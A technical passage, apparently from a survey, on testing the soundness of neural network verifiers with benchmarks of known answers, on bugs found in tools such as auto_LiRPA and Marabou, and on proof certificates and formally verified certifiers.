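Testers can get around the missing answers by building problems whose answers they know. For the SAT-ReLU benchmark, Edoardo Manino generated 100 random logical formulas, each with between 2 and 100 variables. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and it is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. Manino then turned each formula into a network with one hidden layer.

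A simple encoding of this kind uses 0 for false and 1 for true. The clause above becomes the neuron ReLU(c − a − b). It returns 1 if a and b are 0 and c is 1, which is the only way to make the clause false, and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and the second output has to rule these out. For each variable it adds

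ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1),

which is 0 at a = 0 and a = 1 and positive in between. The query asks for an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

In this encoding, every counterexample lies at a corner of the input region. A verifier that rounds a limit inward by any amount cuts off some of the corners and may miss the only counterexample. The benchmark can therefore expose rounding errors as well as bugs.

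Most verifiers run an attack before they attempt a proof. If the formula is satisfiable, the attack may find a solution first, in which case the part of the verifier that produces proofs never runs. Tsao and Talbot switched the attacks off in their test of nine SAT-ReLU problems. In that test, PyRAT gave two wrong verdicts when running on a graphics processor, both of them "unsat" for formulas that have a solution.

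Two false proofs show that this configuration is unsound, but they are weak evidence of how often it fails. The nine problems all come from one artificial family, and even if they were a random sample, two errors in nine would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 3% to 60%. In the 2025 competition, PyRAT made at most two detected errors in about 2,090 verdicts, but it ran on a machine without a graphics processor, so that record doesn't contradict the test. For 2026, its developers chose a machine with a graphics processor.

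### Counterexamples that attacks miss

Zhou and colleagues wanted problems whose counterexamples only the tester knows. They couldn't simply take a network with an ordinary counterexample, because the verifier's own attack would probably find it. They therefore trained networks to be wrong at one chosen point and right almost everywhere around it:

1. Choose a random input and give it a random class. Then choose a point close to a corner of the region around it, by shifting every coordinate by 98% to 100% of ε.
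2. Train the network to prefer the wrong class at that point by a margin of only 0.01. A larger margin makes the counterexample easier to find.
3. At the same time, attack the network with PGD and train it to classify the inputs found in this way correctly. Reuse the inputs from the last 300 rounds, because correcting one input often spoils another.
4. After training, run much stronger attacks, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discard every problem for which they find a counterexample.

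Step 3 was essential. When Zhou and colleagues trained only on the latest inputs, no planted counterexamples stayed hidden in any of the four settings they tried. With 300 rounds of inputs, on average between 6 and 10 of every 10 stayed hidden.

The final benchmark has 26 small networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from an input that the network classifies correctly, while ε was 0.2 or 0.5. The benchmark also contains 260 problems with no planted counterexample, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

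Four verifiers took the test, some of them in several versions. "Splitting" refers to how the tool divides a problem during branch and bound.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
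| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None, but it can't process transformers |
| PyRAT | 0 | None, but it can't process transformers |

The average-pooling errors occurred because the bound-propagation library auto_LiRPA assumed that pooling windows never overlap. An average-pooling layer slides a window over the image and replaces the values inside with their mean. Neighbouring windows overlap if the window moves by less than its width. For the four values a, b, c and d and a window of two, moving by two gives (a + b)/2 and (c + d)/2, while moving by one also gives (b + c)/2. When windows overlapped, auto_LiRPA bounded the wrong function without any warning. Its developers have since fixed this.

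α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use auto_LiRPA, which explains why they failed on the same networks. If a user had run both tools as a cross-check, they would often have agreed on the false proof. SuperSimple builds on this library too. Agreement between verifiers is much better evidence if they share no code, and many also share a solver such as Gurobi.

Marabou's developers suspected that the cause was its connection to Gurobi's quadratic programming engine, but the cause remains unknown. One warning sign was that, among the other 260 problems, the 2023 version of Marabou "proved" every one that involved a transformer, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none of those.

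VNN-COMP has included a version of SoundnessBench since 2025. Kaulen and colleagues state that every property in it is false, so the competition version lacks the decoys. A tool can therefore avoid the penalty on this benchmark by never claiming a proof there, even if it is unsound on other benchmarks.

### Networks with a mathematical proof of robustness

Troxell and colleagues took the opposite approach and built problems whose properties are true by construction. One of their methods uses pairs of neurons that can't both output zero. For example, the inputs to ReLU(x + 0.1) and ReLU(0.1 − x) always add up to 0.2, so at least one input, and therefore the larger output, is 0.1 or more. A verifier that bounds each neuron separately for x between −1 and 1 finds that either output could be zero, and needs much more computation to prove the property. Adding more pairs can make the problem harder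 without changing the answer.

They used nine such methods to generate 225 problems and ran five verifiers on them:

| Verifier | Proved | False alarms | Undecided | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false alarms to numerical tolerances. For some problems they computed the exact radius at which the predicted class first changes and set ε to 99.9% of it. The class never changes within that ε. At the worst input, however, the correct class's score may lead by less than the tool's tolerance, in which case the tool reports a violation.

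Every property in these 225 problems is true, so they can't reveal a false proof, and a program that always answers "proved" would score perfectly. Some of the known answers are also less certain than others. For 31 problems, the answer depends on a solver because the exact radius comes from a mixed-integer program, and some of these have ε at 99.99% of the computed radius. Another 22 use polynomial networks. Troxell and colleagues kept each of these if a numerical search from 50 random starting points found no violation, which is evidence of robustness but not a proof.

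In a separate test they set ε above the exact radius, so that the properties were false. This exposed a bug in a popular verifier that they don't name. When a query joined several conditions with "or", the tool checked each one but returned only the last result. Suppose the query for the property −0.5 ≤ y ≤ 0.5 of the |x| network lists y > 0.5 first and y < −0.5 second. The input x = 1 satisfies the first condition, but no input satisfies the second. A tool with this bug would report "unsat" and so "prove" a false property. With the conditions in the other order, it would give the right answer. The bug appeared only when the tool first simplified the problem with a mixed-integer solver, and the developers accepted a fix.

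Every robustness query for a classifier with three or more classes contains such an "or", so the bug affected the most common kind of property.

### Testing without known answers

The "or" bug suggests another kind of test. If two versions of a problem must have the same answer, a verifier that proves one and finds a counterexample to the other has made a mistake, even if nobody knows the correct answer. The simplest way to create two such versions is to reorder the conditions in a query.

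ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites the network instead. It looks for stable neurons, whose ReLU is always on or always off in the region, and replaces them with unstable ones that compute the same result. For example, if x lies between 1 and 3, then ReLU(x) is simply x. But x also equals

ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(2 − x) + 2,

and both of these neurons switch within the region. The new network is the same function on real numbers but much harder to verify.

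Li and Nguyen designed the tool to make old benchmarks challenging again. In the 2025 competition, it supplied rewritten problems from ACAS Xu and three image benchmarks, alongside the originals and with three times the time limit. It can also help find errors, but Troxell and colleagues point out that the new problem inherits the old one's answer, so the new answer is a guess if the old one was. Rewriting can also change how the network rounds, so a disagreement very close to the numerical limit may not be a bug.

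A developer can also test the bounds inside a verifier. ACT, another 2026 entry, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values stay within its computed bounds. For example, one run of the |x| network at x = 0 would expose code that fails to swap bounds for negative weights, because the output 0 lies outside the computed interval [1, 1]. This check is more sensitive than waiting for a false verdict, because it can expose a wrong bound on any neuron even when the final verdict is right. It can't detect a bound that is slightly too tight if no sample produces a value close to it.

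After a test fails, the developer still has to find the bug in the verifier using a network with thousands of neurons. DelBugV, by Elsaleh and Katz, automates part of this work. It repeatedly shrinks the network, keeping each change that still triggers the bug, until a small example remains.

### What kinds of faults have these tests found?

| Fault | Effect | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| auto_LiRPA ignored overlapping pooling windows | False proofs | Coding |
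| An unnamed verifier counted only the last condition of an "or" | False proofs | Coding |
| Agate's code spoiled its counterexamples | Invalid counterexamples | Coding |
| Tools accepted near-violations close to the exact radius | False alarms | Mostly tolerance |
| Counterexamples failed on another machine | Disputed verdicts | Rounding when the network runs |
| SobolBox inferred bounds from samples | False proofs | Unsound method |
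| Marabou 2023 failed on tanh and transformers | False proofs | Unknown, possibly its use of Gurobi |
| PyRAT failed on a graphics processor | False proofs | Unknown, possibly rounding |

When developers of verifiers meant to be sound traced a false proof to its source, they found an ordinary programming mistake. Rounding alone can also cause false proofs. Zombori and colleagues produced thousands this way, but they had to build networks for the purpose. Coding errors are easier to identify because the developer can point to the faulty line, whereas a wrong verdict caused by rounding may look the same as one caused by an undiscovered bug.

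The table contains no encoding errors because these tests can't detect them. Each test uses the network file and query it supplies as the definition of the problem.

### What a clean record is worth

α,β-CROWN made no detected errors among 1,493 proofs in the 2025 competition. If a tool errs at random with probability p, the chance of no errors in n proofs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,493, this chance drops below 5% once p exceeds 0.2%. If the competition had exposed every false proof, the record would thus be good evidence of an error rate below 0.2% on problems of this kind.

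But the competition exposes a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. If that happens for one false proof in ten, the same record is compatible with an error rate of 2%. The real detection rate is unknown and depends on the benchmark. The CIFAR-100 benchmark retains some problems with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to catch unsound tools. However, a tool that runs its own attack first can find these counterexamples and may never attempt a proof.

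Zhou and colleagues measured their benchmark's sensitivity by planting bugs in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. In one experiment, the tools randomly discarded some of the subproblems during branch and bound, as if they had already solved them. On the four networks tested, they had to discard at least 38% before the benchmark revealed any false proofs. In another, the tools shrank the input region and all the intermediate bounds, and the benchmark revealed no false proofs until the reduction reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network. Rounding errors are many orders of magnitude smaller than these planted bugs, so passing the benchmark is almost no evidence of numerical soundness.

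The main reason is that the problems are hard. A tool that runs out of time makes no false claim, and most tools solved fewer than half of the ordinary problems in the benchmark. On the networks with tanh, for example, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT proved nothing, so their lack of false proofs there is not evidence that they are sound.

A verifier's record also applies only to the version, settings and hardware that produced it. The version of α,β-CROWN entered in VNN-COMP 2024 contained the pooling bug, which presumably went unnoticed because few competition networks have overlapping windows. Marabou failed in its 2023 version but not in its 2024 version, and PyRAT failed on a graphics processor. Users should therefore test a verifier on networks with the same operators as their own, with the settings and machine they plan to use. Zhou and colleagues have published their training method,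 so users can plant counterexamples in their own networks. If the verifier reports that a property with a planted counterexample holds, it has a bug. If it times out, the test is uninformative and the user needs to make it easier.

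## Can a verdict be checked without trusting the verifier?

A "proved" verdict can come with evidence that is easy to check, just as a "violated" verdict comes with a counterexample. During its search, the verifier can record why each part of the input region contains no counterexample. A separate program, the proof checker, then checks each step of this record, which is called a proof certificate. The user has to trust the checker but not the verifier. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier because it needs no heuristics or search. Solvers for logical formulas have long produced certificates that can be checked this way.

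### Farkas' lemma

The evidence rests on a theorem about linear inequalities, Farkas' lemma. Take a list of constraints aᵢ·v ≤ bᵢ on a vector v of real numbers. Exactly one of these statements is true:

- Some v satisfies all the constraints.
- There are multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 for which the sum of λᵢaᵢ is zero and the sum of λᵢbᵢ is negative.

The multipliers are the certificate. Any v that satisfied every constraint would also satisfy the weighted sum of the constraints, but that sum reduces to the false inequality that 0 is at most a negative number.

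For the network that computes |x|, the query asks for an output above 1.5. The upper lines of the linear relaxation and the query give three constraints:

h1 − 0.5x ≤ 0.5

h2 + 0.5x ≤ 0.5

−h1 − h2 ≤ −1.5

With all three multipliers equal to 1, the left sides cancel and the sum is 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so no counterexample exists. Checking the multipliers takes one addition per constraint, even if a solver took millions of steps to find them.

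A checker uses only the easy half of the lemma, that multipliers of this kind rule out a solution. The harder half, that they exist whenever there is no solution, means the verifier can produce a certificate for every infeasible linear problem.

### From one certificate to a tree

The first two constraints above came from relaxing the ReLUs, so a checker also needs a justification for them. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues avoided such constraints and built their proofs from case splits instead. They added proof production to the verifier Marabou, and knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could produce proofs.

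In their format, the linear part of the problem consists of equations and of bounds on each variable. With z1 and z2 for the inputs of the two ReLUs, the equations for the small network are

z1 − x = 0, z2 + x = 0 and h1 + h2 − y = 0.

The variables x, z1 and z2 lie between −1 and 1, h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 1, and y is at least 1.5. These constraints alone can be satisfied together, for example by x = 0 and h1 = h2 = 0.75, so the verifier splits on the first neuron.

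If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0, so the largest possible value of h1 + h2 − y is 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, but the third equation requires it to be 0. The certificate for this case is the weights (0, 0, 1) for the three equations. These weights may be negative, because an equation stays true when both sides change sign.

If z1 ≥ 0, the third equation alone is not enough, because h1 and h2 could still both be 1. Adding the first two equations gives z1 + z2 = 0, so z2 ≤ 0. A ReLU returns 0 for a nonpositive input, which gives the new bound h2 ≤ 0. Then h1 + h2 − y is at most 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, again a contradiction.

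The bound h2 ≤ 0 doesn't follow from the equations alone, so the proof stores a lemma to justify it. The lemma contains the weights (1, 1, 0), which prove z2 ≤ 0, and the name of the rule that derives h2 ≤ 0 from this. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list. Bounds that do follow from the equations need no lemma. For each, Marabou keeps one list of weights that derives it directly from the bounds of the current case, however many steps the search took to find the bound.

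The finished proof is a tree. Its root holds the original query, each branch point is a case split, and each leaf holds weights that lead to a contradiction. At each split, the checker confirms that the two branches are the two phases of a ReLU in the query. If the verifier had omitted the case z1 ≥ 0, the checker would detect the missing branch.

### Marabou's first proofs

Isac and colleagues tested the method on the 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou reported 113 of the 180 queries as unsatisfiable, and its proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, about one in 19,000, but they belonged to 16 queries, so about one proof in seven was incomplete.

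A leaf can be rejected even when the property holds. Isac and colleagues passed each of the 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed in under 20 seconds per leaf that no solution existed. Marabou's verdicts had been right, although some of its evidence was wrong. They suggest this as a general strategy, in which a fast verifier handles most leaves and a slower, more precise solver repairs the few that are rejected. The results for the repaired leaves depend on trusting cvc5 unless it also supplies a proof.

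Recording the proofs made Marabou 5.7% slower on average, and checking them usually took less time than solving. Isac and colleagues measured this slowdown against a version of Marabou without the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs, so the full tool may be faster than this baseline.

### What rounding does to a certificate

Marabou computes its weights in floating point, so they are slightly wrong. Suppose the property of the small network is y ≤ 1.0001, which leaves very little margin. In the case z1 ≤ 0, the correct weights (0, 0, 1) give a total of at most 1 − 1.0001 = −0.0001. If an error changes them to (0.001, 0, 1), the total gains the term 0.001(z1 − x), which can be as large as 0.001. The maximum is then positive, at 0.0009, so the weights no longer prove the property in this case and the checker rejects the leaf.

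As with safe bounds from an approximate solver, errors in the weights can make the checker reject a correct proof but not accept a false one. This protection is lost if the checker also rounds. Suppose the maximum is 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ − 0.5. Its exact value is 0.5, so the checker should reject the leaf. In binary32, evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴ and the result is −0.5, so the checker accepts an invalid certificate.

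Exact arithmetic prevents rounding errors from affecting the check. It takes less computation here than inside a verifier because checking requires only addition, multiplication and comparison. Floating-point numbers are fractions whose denominators are powers of two, and adding or multiplying them always gives another such fraction, while division can give others, such as 1/3. A checker that rounded every step up would also be safe but would reject some valid certificates with small margins.

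### A checker with its own proof

The original Marabou checker is a C++ program that uses floating point, and nobody had proved it correct. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a replacement that computes with exact numbers (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, 2025). Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the program they proved correct is the same one that runs.

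Their theorem states that if the checker accepts a tree, then no values of the variables satisfy the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints at its root. The proof works upward from the leaves. At a leaf, the easy direction of Farkas' lemma rules out a solution. At a split, every solution of the parent problem also solves one of the two branches, so if neither branch has a solution, the parent has none.

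They tested the checker on two sets of small networks: 

| | Vehicle collision | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Proofs rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Average time for Marabou to solve a query | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average time for the C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average time for the Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Checking in Imandra took more than four times as long as solving the query, and hundreds or thousands of times as long as checking in C++. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness to exact arithmetic and to their use of lists, which are easy to reason about but slow to search. They expect better data structures to speed up checking considerably.

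Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs, so the experiment revealed no error in the C++ version. The test was fairly easy, though, because Desmartin and colleagues left out proofs of 5 MB or more and turned off the lemmas that derive bounds from ReLUs, such as h2 ≤ 0 above. Their checker contains code for these lemmas, but they have not yet proved that code sound. Without the h2 ≤ 0 lemma, the small network needs a second split. Large networks can need many extra splits, and Desmartin and colleagues describe the lemmas as key to scaling.

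### The size of the proofs

A counterexample is never longer than the network's input, but a proof can be enormous. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that gave every true property a short proof would show that NP equals coNP. Whether they are equal is a major open problem in complexity theory, so such a method may be impossible.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average proof for ACAS Xu contained about 302,000 lists of weights. Each list has one entry per equation, or about 600 for these networks, so storing every entry in binary64 would take about 1.5 GB. Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 queries with 16 GB available.

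Many of the stored lemmas are useless, because the verifier records each one before it is clear whether the proof requires it. The remedy is to trace which lemmas each contradiction depends on, directly or through other lemmas, and delete the rest. Tracing alone ended the memory failures on ACAS Xu. Marabou proved 107 queries there, up from 82, though 29 queries now ran out of time instead.

More lemmas can be removed if the total stays negative without them. In the case z1 ≥ 0, the lemma h2 ≤ 0 lowers the total from 0.5 to −0.5, so the proof needs it. If the query required y ≥ 2.5, the total would be −1.5 with the lemma and −0.5 without it, so the lemma would be unnecessary. Isac and colleagues remove lemmas as long as the total stays negative, starting with those that contribute least. The table gives averages over the queries that every version of the tool solved.

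| Benchmark | Lists of weights per proof, before and after | Checking time, before and after | Change in solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 s → 7.8 s | +11% |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 → 51,284 | 14 s → 2.6 s | +7% |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 55,343 → 34,853 | 2.7 s → 1.9 s | −2% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 s → 1.0 s | +2% |
| CORA (handwritten digits) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 s → 266 s | +24% |
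| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.32 s → 0.11 s | +5% |

The CORA network is the largest, with seven layers of 250 neurons. Checking its untrimmed proofs took longer than the 1,278 seconds that Marabou needed on average to find them. The checking times are for Marabou's own C++ checker, and an exact checker would probably be much slower.

On one ACAS Xu query, Marabou still either ran out of memory or produced a proof that failed the check, depending on the version. The 2022 experiments had also contained one query with an unusual number of rejected leaves, and Isac and colleagues suspect that Marabou is numerically unstable on it. Without the checker, a user would not have known that anything was wrong with these proofs.

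The method is far from current practice. Isac and colleagues included every competition benchmark on which the proof-producing Marabou scales reasonably well, and there were only four.

Proofs may eventually offset part of the extra computation they require by shortening the search. If a proof shows that a contradiction depends on only a few of the splits above it, the verifier can skip every other branch that contains those splits, because the same contradiction will occur there. *PICID* (2025) uses Marabou-style proofs to learn such combinations of splits during the search.

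### Certificates for the fastest verifiers

Marabou was not among the seven tools ranked in the 2025 competition. Most entrants could not easily have supplied proofs, and the rules did not require them. According to Kaulen and colleagues, CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, nnenum and NNV use star sets, and α,β-CROWN combines linear relaxation with cutting planes, which are additional constraints that tighten its bounds. A common proof format would need rules for all these techniques, and developers add new ones every year.

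The basic certificate for linear relaxation is simple, because the weights CROWN uses to add up its lines are Farkas multipliers, as in the calculation at the beginning of this section. The checker would also have to confirm that each line bounds its ReLU, which it can do by comparing the two at the ends of the neuron's input range. If the verifier tuned the slopes by gradient descent, the checker needs only the final slopes.

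Justifying the input ranges takes the most work. Each line is valid only for a particular range, which the verifier derived from earlier lines, so the proof must also justify the range of every unstable neuron. Branch and bound repeats this in thousands of subproblems.

Producing a checkable proof is harder for verifiers that run on graphics processors. These verifiers are fast because they bound many subproblems at once and discard the intermediate results, which a proof-producing verifier would have to keep or recompute. Many of them also use 32-bit precision, so the weights in their proofs would contain larger errors than those in Marabou's, and an exact checker would reject more leaves.

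A verifier could save space by recording the splits without the weights. The checker would then have to solve each leaf itself, which requires a trustworthy solver and removes much of the advantage of a simple checker.

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced the branch-and-bound verifier NeuralSAT, discussed proof generation as a future extension. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) checks CROWN-style certificates inside the proof assistant Lean. An outside verifier can produce the certificate on any hardware without having to be trusted, because Lean checks the certificate against a formal definition of the network.

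Curved activations such as tanh need their own proof rules. Marabou does not produce proofs for the approximations it uses to bound these functions, so a certificate could not have exposed the errors in its 2023 version, which wrongly reported some properties of networks with tanh as proved.

### What the checker takes for granted

A checked certificate removes the need to trust the verifier's search or arithmetic. It proves only that the problem at the root of the tree has no solution, so someone still has to check that this problem correctly encodes the network and the property.

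The theorem of Desmartin and colleagues assumes that the starting bounds on the hidden neurons are correct, but the verifier normally computes these bounds from the input region. Suppose a bug sets the upper bounds of h1 and h2 to 0.4 instead of 1. For the false property y ≤ 0.9, h1 + h2 − y is then at most 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.1, and the checker correctly accepts a proof of a wrongly stated problem. To prevent this, the checker can compute the starting bounds itself, or the proof can derive them from the input region. Marabou's preprocessing step, which simplifies the query before the search, raises the same problem because it runs before proof production begins.

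The same applies to the code that reads the files. One verifier mentioned earlier returned only the last result when a query joined several conditions with "or". A checker will detect that the proof covers only one condition if it reads the query itself, but may miss the others if it accepts the verifier's translation. Reading the query independently also requires agreement on what the query means, and Roy and colleagues say that the lack of a formal semantics in VNN-LIB 1.0 hindered the development of proof certificates. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend their theorem from the equations to the network query, and then to specifications written in Vehicle.

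A certificate can reveal some encoding mistakes if a person reads it. For the faulty query that required both x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −1, the proof adds −x ≤ −1 to x ≤ −1 and gets 0 ≤ −2. It uses none of the network's weights and no condition on the output, which is a clear sign that the precondition is empty. The checker would accept this proof without a warning.

Exact certificates do not account for the rounding that occurs when the network runs. For example, an exact checker would accept a valid proof that the deceptive version of the |x| network satisfies y ≥ 0.5 for x between 0.5 and 1, even though the running program violates this property.

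## Can the verifier itself be proved correct?

A proof certificate supports a single verdict, whereas a proof that the verifier itself is correct would cover every verdict it gives, with no certificates to store or check. But Tobler and colleagues estimate that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much work as writing it, and the libraries behind today's verifiers run to thousands of lines. Researchers have therefore proved the correctness of only the mathematical rules that verifiers apply, a simplified model of one component, or a complete program much simpler than a competition entry.

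### Proving the bounding rules

Verifiers based on relaxation have a rule for each operation in the network, such as the pair of lines that encloses a ReLU. Developers normally justify each rule on paper, but they also adjust the rules to make a tool faster or its bounds tighter, and the original proof doesn't cover the adjusted version.

*ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small language in which a developer can write such rules in a few dozen lines. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) gave the language a precise meaning and added ProveSound, a program that tries to prove each rule sound, meaning that correct bounds on a neuron's inputs always lead to correct bounds on the neuron. If every rule is sound, correct bounds on the network's inputs lead to correct bounds on its outputs, however many layers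 the network has.

This has to hold for every possible network. ProveSound represents only the neurons that a rule refers to, with symbols for their values, weights and bounds, and asks the SMT solver Z3 whether any choice of these symbols breaks the rule. For the upper line of an unstable ReLU, the question is whether there are numbers l < 0 < u, and a z between l and u, with

max(0, z) > u(z − l)/(u − l).

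The rule has no counterexamples, so it is sound. If a developer forgot to subtract l in the numerator, Z3 could return the counterexample l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1, where the faulty line gives 0.5, below the ReLU's output of 1.

DeepPoly's rule for affine layers is harder to check because it contains a loop. The loop rewrites a bound in terms of earlier and earlier layers, and the number of steps depends on the network. The developer has to supply an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. For an upper bound on y, the invariant is that the current bound is never below y. ProveSound checks that the invariant holds at the start and that each step preserves it.

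Singh and colleagues proved the rules of DeepPoly, CROWN, DeepZ, interval propagation and three less common methods correct. Proving each rule for an operation on one or two neurons, such as ReLU or multiplication, took between 0.06 and 17 seconds. Proving DeepPoly's affine rule took about 15 minutes. They also wrote rules for five operations that existing tools did not support, including the absolute value, and proved each in not much more than five seconds.

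ProveSound's proofs cover networks with any number of layers, but only if each affine layer has at most 2,048 inputs and each pooling window has at most 10. A wider layer needs another, slower run. ProveSound leaves out sigmoid and tanh because checking their rules may be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could always give an answer.

All the errors that ProveSound found in these experiments were in rules that Singh and colleagues had deliberately damaged at random. This is good evidence that it catches mistakes, but not that the published rules contained any. Better evidence that machine-checked proofs find real mistakes comes from the related subject of differentiable logics, which turn a property into a training objective. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) formalises the theory of these logics in the proof assistant Coq and reports errors that this revealed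 in the published theory, including gaps in proofs.

A proved rule can still have a faulty implementation. ProveSound proved the average-pooling rule of DeepPoly and CROWN in less than half a second, but the pooling bug in auto_LiRPA was in the code, so a proof of the rule would not have exposed it. Singh and colleagues name auto_LiRPA among the libraries that are too large and complicated to verify directly. A compiler can now generate executable code from ConstraintFlow rules. This avoids hand-translation mistakes, but users then have to trust the compiler.

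### Proving the code of a small certifier

The certifier of Tobler and colleagues is small enough to prove correct in full. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language in which each procedure comes with a statement of what it requires and ensures. Dafny uses Z3 to prove that the code meets these statements for all inputs, and rejects the program if the proof fails.

The certifier works in two stages. The first runs once per network and computes a table L of Lipschitz bounds, one for each pair of classes. The second takes a list of scores v′ and a radius ε and checks the winner's lead over each other class against these bounds. The theorem about the second stage is this. If it returns "certified", then for every network N and every input v:

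if N(v) = v′ and L contains valid Lipschitz bounds for N, then N gives the same class to every u with ‖u − v‖ ≤ ε.

A separate theorem shows that the first stage's bounds are valid. The second stage does not use the input, because the theorem covers every input that could have produced these scores.

The first stage multiplies the spectral norms of the layers. Each of the two layers in the |x| network has norm √2, so the bound is 2. This is safe but twice as large as necessary, because the output never changes by more than the input does.

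Exact fractions cannot represent √2, so the certifier computes a safe approximation with Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for the square root of x with (r + x/r)/2. Starting from 2, the method gives 1.5, about 1.41667 and about 1.414216 for √2, all above the true value of 1.414213…. To keep numerators and denominators from growing, the certifier truncates the numbers in its norm calculation to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the error.

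Such proofs can catch bugs that look harmless in the code. The older, unverified certifier repeatedly divides a vector by its length, and its programmers added 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, this makes the computed Lipschitz constant about 6% too small. The bug that certified tied scores was in code meant to exclude only the winning class from a comparison. The code excluded every class with the winning score, so nothing remained to compare. In Dafny, the programmer would have had to prove that the constant is an upper bound and that the comparison covers every other class, and both proofs would have failed.

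On a laptop, the first stage of the verified code took 17 minutes for the MNIST network, 20 minutes for Fashion MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10. After that, each output takes about 8 milliseconds. The verified certifier certified 95.74% of the test images for MNIST, 83.65% for Fashion MNIST and 46.12% for CIFAR-10, at most 0.3 percentage points less than the unverified certifier.

The certifier is more limited than its running time suggests. It accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and the CIFAR-10 network of this type classifies 57.7% of images correctly. The most advanced networks trained for this kind of certificate are about 30 percentage points more accurate.

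Dafny accepts some of the mathematics as axioms, without proof: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two textbook facts about matrix norms. All three are true, but a mistyped axiom could let Dafny prove something false, so a reader has to check that each is stated correctly.

The theorem also assumes that N(v) = v′ in exact arithmetic. A network running in floating point usually returns slightly different scores, and the theorem then does not apply. This is why Murray could find false certificates without contradicting what Tobler and colleagues had proved.

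### Proving a model of a Python program

Most verifiers are Python programs that rely on libraries written in C, which Dafny cannot analyse. Davis and colleagues faced this problem with their own verifier, VeRAPAk, so they rewrote its most important component as a model in Dafny and proved properties of the model.

VeRAPAk keeps a queue of undecided input regions and passes them one at a time to another verifier. If the answer is "unknown", VeRAPAk divides the region, searches the parts for counterexamples and adds the parts to the queue. The component that divides regions cuts a box into d equal slices along each of M chosen dimensions, which gives dᴹ smaller boxes. With d = 4 and M = 2, a rectangle of 10 by 8 becomes 16 rectangles of 2.5 by 2. If the program lost one of them, VeRAPAk would not check that part of the region and could report a false property as proved.

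Davis and colleagues proved that the smaller boxes lie inside the original, overlap at most along their edges, and have volumes that add up to the original volume. A missing piece would reduce the total, so nothing is missing. (This argument needs every input to have some range, because a box with a fixed input has no volume.)

They also proved that the loop ends. This is less obvious, because a region on the boundary between two classes may come back as "unknown" every time, and an interval of real numbers can be halved forever. Floating-point numbers eventually run out. If the interval has width W, it is no wider than the smallest positive binary32 number after

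K = ⌈log_d(W/2⁻¹⁴⁹)⌉

cuts. With N inputs, there can be at most N × K rounds of cutting. Davis and colleagues worked out this limit on paper and gave each region in the model a budget of that size, which shrinks whenever the region is divided. Dafny then proves that the budgets run out.

This rules out an infinite loop but does not limit running time in practice. For a 784-pixel image whose pixel values each range over an interval of width 1, with intervals split in half, the budget is 784 × 149 = 116,816 rounds, and each round can at least double the number of regions.

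The model has about 400 lines, three quarters of which are there only to help the proof. Dafny checks it in just over two minutes. The proof assumes that NumPy, the numerical library VeRAPAk uses, sorts correctly, and that the other verifier is right whenever it gives a definite answer. It also assumes real arithmetic for the positions of the cuts.

To connect the model with the Python program, Davis and colleagues used fuzzing, which means testing on many random inputs. They ran the Python code on 100,000 random regions and found no violations of the conditions they had proved in Dafny. But they had to allow for rounding, so they accepted relative errors of up to 10⁻⁴, more than a thousand times the rounding error of one binary32 operation.

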